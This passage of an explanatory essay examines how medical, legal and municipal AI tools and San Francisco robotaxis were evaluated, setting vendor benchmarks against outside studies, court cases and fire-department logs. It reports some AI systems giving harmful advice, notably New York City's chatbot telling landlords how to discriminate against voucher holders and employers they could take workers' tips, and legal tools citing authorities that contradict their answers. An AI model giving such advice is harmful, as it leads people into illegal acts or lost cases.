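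Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that American patients are waiting for tools already in use elsewhere, including software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once. If those tools work, the delay harms patients, particularly in rural hospitals where an X-ray taken at night may go unread for hours.

RSNA opposed the petition outright. It argued that success with one product shows little about the next, because a model for mammograms and a model for lung scans are used on different patients and very different images. The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians, was less absolute and listed changes it would want if the FDA granted the petition. For example, it wanted companies to already have clearance for the same type of device in a relevant area of medicine, and to publish a summary of how each product performs.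 It also wanted sites to send results to an independent national registry, a proposal in which it has an interest because it runs one itself.

The college's members worried that under the exemption, hospitals would have to check the software themselves without being paid for it. Large hospitals might manage, but small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. In 2021 the college had joined RSNA in opposing an earlier government plan to exempt such software permanently (Diagnostic Imaging, *Radiology groups push HHS to reject proposal for permanent de-regulation*).

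The FDA rejected the petition in a letter dated 1 April 2026. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made a product less safe. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency disagreed. With a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

The FDA also disclosed that, over several years, it had put every application for one category of detection software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of the companies already had clearance for similar products. The agency took this as evidence that past clearance does not guarantee good testing, while Harrison.ai took it as a sign that the requirements should be reexamined. The holds are consistent with both explanations. It would be more informative to know how often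 a hold uncovered a product that performed badly and how often the company only had to supply more paperwork.

Harrison.ai now wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone as the main evidence, in place of studies in which radiologists read the same cases with and without it. The American College of Radiology suggested something similar for exempted products, as long as their users were qualified to read the images unaided. Studies with radiologists are expensive, and reading test cases differs from reading in a busy clinic. But the history of CAD is a strong argument against relying on software-only tests, because qualified radiologists used software that marked real cancers and their patients were no better off.

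The FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans more often, which let them update a cleared product in ways the agency has agreed to in advance. Harrison.ai replied that these plans do not solve the problem for software that checks for many conditions at once. In late November 2026, the company announced that the FDA had given breakthrough status to its software for drafting radiology reports, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). That status gives a company more help from the agency during review but does not exempt the product from review.

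## Health chatbots: the developer's tests and outside clinicians' tests

A health chatbot answers patients directly, whereas radiology software gives its results to a doctor, who can disagree with them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

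Doctors worked on both sides of the dispute that followed. Some wrote the marking scheme for OpenAI's main health test, and others wrote the cases in an outside test that ChatGPT Health partly failed.

### How HealthBench works

OpenAI released its test, HealthBench, in May 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic conversations, covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. Each conversation ends with a user's question, which the model must answer.

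The doctors also wrote a checklist for each conversation. TechRound reports 48,562 items in total, or about ten per conversation. Each item is worth up to 10 points, and some subtract points for bad advice. Another language model, GPT-4.1, scores the answer against the checklist on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a user describes chest pain. The checklist gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 6 points for each of five other things, such as explaining the possible causes. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance scores 30 out of 40, or 75%. Doctors can prevent such a high score by adding a heavy penalty for leaving the ambulance out, but an average over 5,000 conversations may still hide a rare and dangerous mistake.

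HealthBench is nonetheless a clear advance on multiple-choice medical exams, because the model has to write an answer a patient could use. Shah, who works on a rival set of medical tests called MedHELM, told Fierce Healthcare that physician-written checklists were "a very good way to do such evaluations" (*OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*).

HealthBench scores have risen quickly. OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3, its strongest model on the test in spring 2025. The company said at the time that models "already outperform experts in writing responses" to the test's examples, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

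A harder version, HealthBench Professional, followed in 2026. OpenAI chose many cases that had been difficult for its own recent models, and it asked specialists to answer every question with unlimited time and access to the web. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists scores of 43.7 for the physicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59 for the same model in ChatGPT for Clinicians. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5, according to LLM Reference, which warns that Anthropic scores the test differently. On HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of the original conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.1. Both of its scores are adjusted for length, presumably because a long answer can satisfy more items on a checklist. OpenAI still uses HealthBench for new releases, including GPT-6 Astra in September.

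### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbot's triage, meaning its judgment of how urgently a patient needs care. Clinicians at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other usually added test results or vital signs. The team varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made it hard to get care. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 versions, or 960 answers in all.

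Three physicians used published guidelines to decide the right level of care for each vignette, and they agreed closely. They accepted either of two neighbouring levels for half the vignettes. The table covers the other half, which had a single right answer.

| Right level of care | Vignettes | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35% | – | 65% |
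| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48% | 52% | – |

ChatGPT Health tended to choose the middle levels of urgency. It told 64.8% of people who could safely have stayed at home to seek care, usually an appointment within weeks and never the emergency department. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) gives the same figure but incorrectly says that these people were told to seek immediate care.

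The 52% figure for emergencies comes from 33 of 64 answers on only two conditions. For a worsening asthma attack, 28 of 32 answers were not urgent enough. ChatGPT Health identified the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. For diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood, 5 of 32 answers were not urgent enough. All five came from the version with laboratory results, and some treated the patient's normal potassium as reassuring.

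When the journal's reviewers asked about the small number of emergencies, the team tested four more: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Across all six conditions, 17% of answers were not urgent enough. Neither 17% nor 52% is an estimate of how often real users get dangerous advice, because the researchers chose the mix of cases. One reviewer in the study's *Peer Review File* (2026) also pointed out that most of the 16 variations barely changed the answers, so the study amounted to fewer than 960 separate tests. The team accepted that the emergency sample was small but argued that these errors could seriously harm patients. That seems right, because a few vignettes can show that a dangerous fault exists, even if they can't show how common it is.

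The researchers also examined a banner that ChatGPT Health can display to direct suicidal users to a crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms, and in none when the message also included normal laboratory results. Mount Sinai described the alerts in its announcement as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The supplementary tables to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* support inconsistency more strongly than inversion. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers to patients who had a method in mind and in 23 of 96 answers to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method. In each group, all the banners came from a single scenario. Still, the banner appeared in only 41 of 224 answers about suicidal thoughts, which is too few for a reliable safeguard.

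### Does the answer format explain the failures?

The team told ChatGPT Health to pick one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. A reviewer objected that patients don't write such prompts and that the model might have hedged if allowed to answer freely. The researchers replied that a fixed format made the answers comparable, and added the objection to the paper's limitations. They expected real users to get worse results because those users' messages would be less complete.

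In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 60 vignettes. They varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer. They could not check whether ChatGPT Health had improved because it was not available in their region.

| Message | Form of answer | Acceptable advice, all vignettes | Emergencies rated not urgent enough |
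|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 82% | 17% |
| Original, without the answer instructions | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 84% | 21% |

Letting the models answer freely made their emergency results look worse, partly because the urgency scale has no level for "today". In free text, the models typically told emergency patients to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department at once if, say, a blood sugar reading was high. The automated judges counted this as "within 24–48 hours". In 60% of all free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient still had to check or report. A real patient could reply, but the test ended after one message.

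In all four formats, the models mostly failed to recommend the emergency department when given only the asthma patient's symptoms, so the format does not explain everything. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suspect that the label is wrong, because the physician who reviewed a sample of the models' answers did not think this patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. But Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that "no experienced clinician would delay" in such a case. The disagreement over asthma is therefore partly between doctors, and a better model could not resolve it.

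Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch. According to their log, the underlying model was a version of GPT-5-mini, a small model that OpenAI has long since surpassed. Later tests of other models had mixed results. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, compared with 11 of 50 for Grok 4.1. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 answers that underrated a psychiatric emergency. The chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23, as they did in almost all their answers, so a user could not have identified the bad advice from the confidence expressed.

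### Where people and chatbots lose information

In the psychiatric test, each message contained every fact needed to choose the right level of care, and half of the messages ran to more than 560 words. Few worried people write messages that long and complete. Bean and colleagues at Oxford studied members of the public asking their own questions. They gave adults descriptions of common medical problems and randomly assigned them to decide what care to seek using either a chatbot or whatever they would normally use.

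The models gave accurate advice when working from the descriptions alone. But the UCSF physician Sumant Ranji writes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that their accuracy "dropped dramatically" when participants supplied the information. Participants with a chatbot did no better than those without one.

Participants left out important symptoms. The models sometimes focused too much on a single term or responded differently to similar symptoms, and participants misinterpreted some of the replies.

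Small losses at each step add up. Suppose 70% of users mention the decisive symptom, the model names the right condition in 95% of those conversations, and 60% of the users who see the right answer recognise it as the important one. If no other users identify the right condition, the overall share who do is 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 40%. Raising the model's accuracy from 95% to 100% would increase that share only to 42%. Getting every user to mention the symptom would increase it to 57%, so a developer might gain more by training the model to ask questions than by improving its medical knowledge.

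Newer models may do this better than the older ones in the Oxford study. Of the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 37% contained at least one direct question. The Oxford participants were also acting out someone else's illness, and people may describe their own symptoms more fully.

There is some evidence that AI can help patients choose care. In a study by Cotte and colleagues, summarised by Cheng (2026) in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, patients were less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately after using an AI symptom-assessment platform. A tool built only to assess symptoms may be better than a general chatbot at getting the details it needs from patients.

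### AI advice to clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda and its software supplier built AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit but leaves every decision to the clinician. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice, and red for a warning that the clinician must acknowledge.

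Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated 5,666 of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one avoided in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. The tool needed a lot of staff support. In the first month, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved, and Penda responded by coaching them and giving them feedback on their individual records.

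OpenAI funded the study of AI Consult, helped analyse it and chose the physicians who rated the visits. The physicians saw only the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the measured improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Ratings by GPT-4.1, the model that marks HealthBench, showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. This gap is a reason to check automated ratings against human ratings before relying on the size of a measured effect.

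*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Expert reviewers again rated diagnoses, notes and treatment plans better with the tool. But treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it.

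Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, but the decrease was not statistically significant. The adjustment is reasonable because the two groups' patients were distributed very unevenly across the 16 clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. But the adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A co-author told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

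The trial found no serious harm caused by the tool but was too small to rule out rare harms. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that triggered red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians rejected the advice entirely in 23% of these cases. GPT-4o scored only 32% on HealthBench, so a model with a modest score can still be useful when it works in the background and a trained person reads its advice.

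### Which question each test answers

HealthBench measures whether a model writes what doctors want to see in reply to a given conversation. Developers can use it to compare models or to notice when an update has made one worse. Triage vignettes are better for finding out whether a model makes a particular dangerous mistake, such as underestimating an asthma attack. So OpenAI could report a record score while a clinician correctly warned patients not to rely on the same model in an emergency.

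The Oxford study tested whether ordinary people make better decisions with a chatbot than without one, which is closer to what a company needs to know before offering one to the public. The Kenyan trial examined whether patients recover better, but it tested a tool for clinicians, so its reassuring safety results do not apply to people using a chatbot alone. None of these studies followed people who had asked ChatGPT Health about their own symptoms. Such a study would need to record how many of them went to an emergency department, how many should have gone, and what similar people did without the chatbot.

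## Legal research tools: what counts as a made-up citation

Companies selling AI research tools to lawyers and the academics who tested those tools gave very different accounts of how often the tools "hallucinate", or make things up, even though anyone can look up whether a court case exists. Much of the disagreement was over what "hallucinate" meant, as with the definition of sepsis in the dispute over Epic's model.

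In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the court sanctioned New York lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated American legal research. Both soon offered AI tools that they said avoided made-up citations.

### How the tools work

The tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a legal database for documents related to the user's question, then passes text from those documents to a language model, which writes an answer with links to its sources. If a user asks when an obscure case was decided, an ordinary chatbot may make up a plausible year, but a RAG tool can take the year from the court's opinion.

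Legal research tools usually search for text that resembles the question, but a similar-sounding case may come from another state, or a later court may have overruled it. When researchers asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real decision by another judge in a case whose plaintiff was called William Luther. The model can also misstate what the search finds. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' rights to what they created in the game Second Life, when the court had only described an announcement by the game's owner.

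LexisNexis nonetheless advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

### The Stanford study

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 questions, which they registered in advance so that they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exams, and 70 concerned law that varied between places or had changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption. The team, which included legal scholars and computer scientists, scored every answer by hand. Another reader rescored 48 answers and agreed with the original score on 85% of them.

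The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They called an answer incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave no source. The last row of the table is calculated from the rows above it.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
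| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | 21% | 44% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, had as low a hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI mainly because it answered so few questions. Westlaw's answers were the longest, at about 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include an error. The 33% is the share of answers with at least one error, which is a poor guide to how many individual citations were wrong.

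### Which product to test

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's main tool. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on a library of guides and articles for practising lawyers. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) criticised this as comparing unlike products. Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* said the company had designed the product to decline questions outside that library. LexisNexis promoted the comparison in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

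Thomson Reuters had a fair point, and it then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool. The updated preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) showed that this tool answered about twice as many questions accurately as Ask Practical Law AI, but also hallucinated about twice as often.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests had found about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Both figures could be right, because the Stanford questions were deliberately difficult and the researchers did not present their results as the error rate in everyday use. But lawyers could examine Stanford's questions and scoring rules, while Thomson Reuters asked them to trust an internal test.

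### Two meanings of "hallucination"

LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that "linked" meant a user could open the cited source. If a citation had no link, the company had been unable to verify it. Dahn also meant "nearly zero" more narrowly, explaining that Westlaw's testers did not often see "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". On this definition, a citation is sound if the case exists.

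A lawyer needs a cited case to support the statement and still be good law, meaning that no later court or legislature has overturned the relevant rule. Magesh and colleagues point out that, under the vendors' definition, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question and still count as free of hallucinations.

One Lexis+ AI answer in the study shows the difference. It stated that if a driver cannot produce identification, police may search parts of the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet. It cited *People v. Lopez*, a California Supreme Court decision, and described an earlier case, *Arturo D.*, in which the court had upheld such a search.

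*Lopez* is a real case, so the citation passes the vendor's test. But the court in *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.*, so the cited case contradicts the answer, and the rule in the answer is no longer good law. A prosecutor who copied the citation into a brief would direct the judge to the decision that defeats the prosecutor's argument. A defence lawyer who trusted the answer might fail to challenge an illegal search.

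Checking that the cited case is still valid would not always be enough either. Before the main study, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the legal standard for abortion restrictions. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned and that LexisNexis's citation checker marked positively. But the answer relied on a passage describing *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. To find the mistake, a lawyer would have to read the passage and know that *Casey* had been overruled.

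*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging each legal claim by whether the cited authority supports it for the relevant place, date and stage of the case. Careful lawyers already do something close to this. Using the narrow definition can also make the tools look worse than they are. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reports that the Stanford team found "fabricated citations" in 17–33% of responses, but that range covers every kind of false statement and unsupported citation, and many of the cited cases were real.

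### How dangerous is a real case with the wrong meaning?

In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) accepted that "hallucination" was too narrow a term and preferred "errors". Dahn rated a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer as low-risk, because lawyers would notice it when they read the case. Magesh and colleagues thought such errors might be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. Who is right depends largely on whether lawyers read the cases.

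Dahn also wrote that lawyers would have to check every answer even if only 1% contained errors. This is sound advice, because a brief with 20 citations, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, has an 18% chance of containing at least one wrong citation. But checking takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

Thomson Reuters has since moved closer to the researchers' view. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) writes that citing a real case for a claim it doesn't support "can be more dangerous" than inventing a case. Alexander is the company's vice president for the reliability of CoCounsel, its AI legal assistant.

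### AI against lawyers

Newer tools have done well in comparisons with lawyers. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, an October 2025 benchmark, compared three specialist legal products and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on 200 research questions supplied by law firms. The lawyers worked without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. The AI products averaged 74% to 78%, and the lawyers averaged 69%.

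Accuracy counted for half of each score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%. ChatGPT and the specialist products were equally accurate, at 80%, but the specialist products scored six points higher on sources. Lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, particularly where the answer required context or judgment. They may have lost points for giving shorter answers.

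These results are good evidence that AI can answer many research questions at least as well as a lawyer working without it. They are less useful for estimating how often its citations are unsound, because an answer that was correct and well presented but cited nothing useful would still have scored 60%.

The benchmark also leaves out the products in the Stanford study. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and another company, vLex, withdrew before publication, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Because Vals AI lets vendors withdraw, its published scores may make the industry look better than it is. LexisNexis had also withdrawn from Vals AI's first study, telling Artificial Lawyer that a product upgrade had made the results out of date (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025).

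Thomson Reuters now has its own benchmark. Alexander reports that CoCounsel completed each of 50 complex tasks in under eight minutes, compared with an estimated six hours for a lawyer. Experienced attorneys preferred its work to the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks. The benchmark checks whether sources support the claims attached to them, but Alexander gives no error rate for this.

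*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested the second definition more directly. Models read a passage from a court opinion and chose from a list what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right answer with a similar one from another case, so that "none of these" was correct. On those questions, six generative models, most of them small and cheap, chose a wrong answer 38% to 86% of the time. A model called Jev, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so 30% of the time. But it also answered "none" on 26% of the questions where the right answer was on the list, which would lead a lawyer to do an unnecessary check.

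AI can also check the citations in a finished brief. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from briefs and tested whether models could find them. GPT-5, the best of the five models, had a sensitivity of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%, which together imply that about 59% of its warnings were false alarms. All five models had trouble with subtle errors, though newer models may do better. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which models accept a citation to the right case but the wrong page.

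### What courts have done

Judges have had to decide whether citing a real case is enough. In *United States v. Farris* (6th Cir. 2026), a court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, used CoCounsel to draft the briefs appealing a prison sentence. The judges became suspicious partly because one file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". Three suspect passages attributed false quotations to real authorities. The brief also misstated the outcome of *United States v. Washington*, saying the court had reversed a longer sentence when it had upheld the increase.

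The court held that citing real authorities "does not absolve" Howe. It removed Howe from the case, refused payment for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. It also cited the Stanford study as a warning that even tools from trusted legal companies can be inaccurate. Howe had spent six hours working on the AI's draft of the main brief, which weakens Dahn's assumption that lawyers will catch these errors as they work.

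Demir cites a public tracker listing 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 (42%), someone cited a real authority for something it did not support, so a check for invented cases alone would miss a large part of the problem. We can't use these figures to estimate how often AI tools make mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI or how many errors courts didn't catch.

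Penalties for false citations vary. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case over false AI citations and later ordered the attorney responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Some proposed rules cover both definitions. Demir reports that the State Bar of California wants lawyers to verify that authorities exist and are accurate, and that a Texas proposal covers fabricated quotations and holdings as well as citations. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a growing expectation that each side will also check the other's citations.

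### New York City's business chatbot

Lawyers have the training to check an answer. In 2023 New York City launched a chatbot, built on Microsoft's cloud platform, to help business owners understand the city's rules. In March 2024 reporters at The Markup and THE CITY showed that it was telling businesses to break the law. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot* reports that the chatbot advised landlords how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and told employers they could take part of their workers' tips. A housing or employment lawyer could have recognized that both answers were wrong, but a shop owner might have followed them.

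The city kept the chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problems but said the chatbot needed real-world use to improve. THE CITY's 2024 article of the same title described a recording in which an official had said to "expect some bumps" with new technology. Readers who tried the chatbot after the first story appeared still got illegal advice.

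The city also warned users not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. That was a poor remedy, because business owners were using the chatbot to find out what the law required. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible" in NYU's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, so the dispute was not simply between lawyers and engineers.

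Zohran Mamdani became mayor on 1 January 2026 and decided to end the chatbot. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reported on 30 January that the city had not yet set a date to take it down; VICE describes it as discontinued. Mamdani cited its cost, about half a million dollars, so the decision does not show whether the chatbot's answers had improved since 2024.

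## Robotaxis in San Francisco: the fire department against crash statistics

San Francisco could not shut down the driverless taxis on its streets the way New York could shut down its own chatbot. In 2023 Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, wanted to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. The fire department objected that the cars kept getting in its way, while the companies wanted regulators to judge the cars by how often they crashed.

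### What firefighters logged

By June 2023, fire chief Jeanine Nicholson had counted 39 incidents that year in which robotaxis blocked first responders, and she said the cars were "not ready for prime time", according to SFist's *SF Fire Chief Fumes Over Self-Driving Robotaxis Blocking First Responders* (2023). By early August, the department had about 50 written reports of cars blocking fire stations and routes to emergencies, driving into places where crews were working, and hitting or nearly hitting firefighters and equipment. Mission Local (2023) reported that crews filed these incidents as unusual occurrences until June, when the department renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident".

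City officials presented the log to state regulators on 7 August in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023). They also knew of almost 600 incidents of all kinds since driverless service began, but thought these were a fraction of the total. Neither company disclosed how often its cars stopped unexpectedly. City records showed stops lasting from minutes to hours.

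A firefighter can wave or shout at a human driver to move, but if the car is empty, somebody has to reach the company's remote advisor, and the company may have to send staff to move it. After reviewing incidents, both companies admitted that their advisors had made mistakes. Waymo said it had trained more than 900 of the city's police officers and firefighters. The city replied that the training did not address the problems crews were having.

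Firefighters also worried about the fleets growing. The companies had hundreds of cars in the city, and Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had told investors that the city had room for several thousand Cruise cars alone. Fifty reports in just over seven months is about one every four days, so a fleet ten times as large would produce more than two a day if incidents rose in proportion to the number of cars. The officials said a fire can double in size in a minute, so even a short delay could matter.

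### Crashes per mile

Cruise and Waymo based their arguments on crash rates per mile, and Cruise published a benchmark for human ride-hail drivers on its website. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco and found Waymo's rate below the human benchmark and Cruise's well above it. The comparison covered only about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise.

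The city also cited crash rates, estimating that Waymo's cars were involved in injury collisions at 1.3 times the national average for human drivers, according to Auto Connected Car News' *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2023). The California Public Utilities Commission rejected the estimate in *Resolution TL-19144* (2023). The estimate seemed to rest on two collisions in 1.9 million miles, both with a safety driver in the Waymo. In one, another car hit the Waymo from behind while the Waymo waited at a red arrow. In the other, a driver steered around a merging Waymo and allegedly hit a pickup truck, but neither vehicle touched the Waymo.

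The commission was right about the statistics. The city's figure of 1.3 times the national average rested on only two events, so it was compatible with a true rate of anything from about 0.16 to 4.7 times that average. But the commission also said it was encouraged that Waymo's cars had injured nobody in California when driving without a safety driver, and that evidence was equally thin. The city's figures imply that human drivers average about 0.8 injury collisions per million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have about a 45% chance of driving a million miles without one.

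### Why the city could not stop the expansion

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars can operate safely on public roads, and under what conditions. The state's utilities commission licenses companies that carry passengers for money. Cities can enforce traffic law, but they have no say over either agency's permits. Los Angeles asked the commission to give cities that power, and the commission refused.

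San Francisco wanted the companies to expand in steps rather than be banned. It asked that they stay out of downtown and off the streets at rush hour at first, and that they publish data showing they could avoid interfering with emergency crews. The commission answered that its rules, adopted in 2020, required neither gradual growth nor any particular safety record. An applicant needed a DMV permit and a complete, reasonable plan for protecting passengers. The commission would not change the area and hours the DMV had approved, and it left the city's proposals to a separate rule-making process.

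It did accept that unplanned stops and interference with crews were hazards, but it called the city's examples "anecdotes" and said they were not robust enough to change its decision. That was unfair to the fire department, because regulators collected no data on such incidents and the companies had the records needed to compile statistics. City officials had pointed out the lack of data three days before the vote.

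The commission approved both companies' applications on 10 August by three votes to one. The dissenting commissioner wanted to know how the companies would keep their cars out of emergency scenes, and asked to delay the vote until November. Mission Local (2023) reported that one of the three who voted in favour had been Cruise's lawyer from 2019 to 2021. A rejection or delay would not have taken the cars off the streets, because both companies could already offer driverless rides for free, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) explains. The city asked the commission to suspend the approvals, arguing that they would cause serious harm.

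Days later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck on its way to an emergency, according to Hetzner (2023). The collision injured the Cruise car's passenger, and the DMV told the company to halve its fleet. The collision was a rare event that belonged in both the crash statistics and the fire department's log.

### The October crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

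Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and filed the findings with the commission (Cruise, 2024). The car's software was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over after some less serious ones. Just before impact, its laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software misjudged where she was and wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over procedure would have allowed it to stay, but an error in its map made it keep going. The software never recognised that a person was underneath the car, which finally stopped because its wheels were not turning as expected.

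Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on. It thought the first collision might have been unavoidable. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points to a calculation in the same investigation showing that the car could have avoided the pedestrian by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 21.5 feet ahead. At 18.4 mph, the car needs about 14 feet to stop under hard braking, which leaves roughly a quarter of a second to react. No human driver could count on reacting that fast, but the industry often cites superhuman reaction times as a reason to trust its cars.

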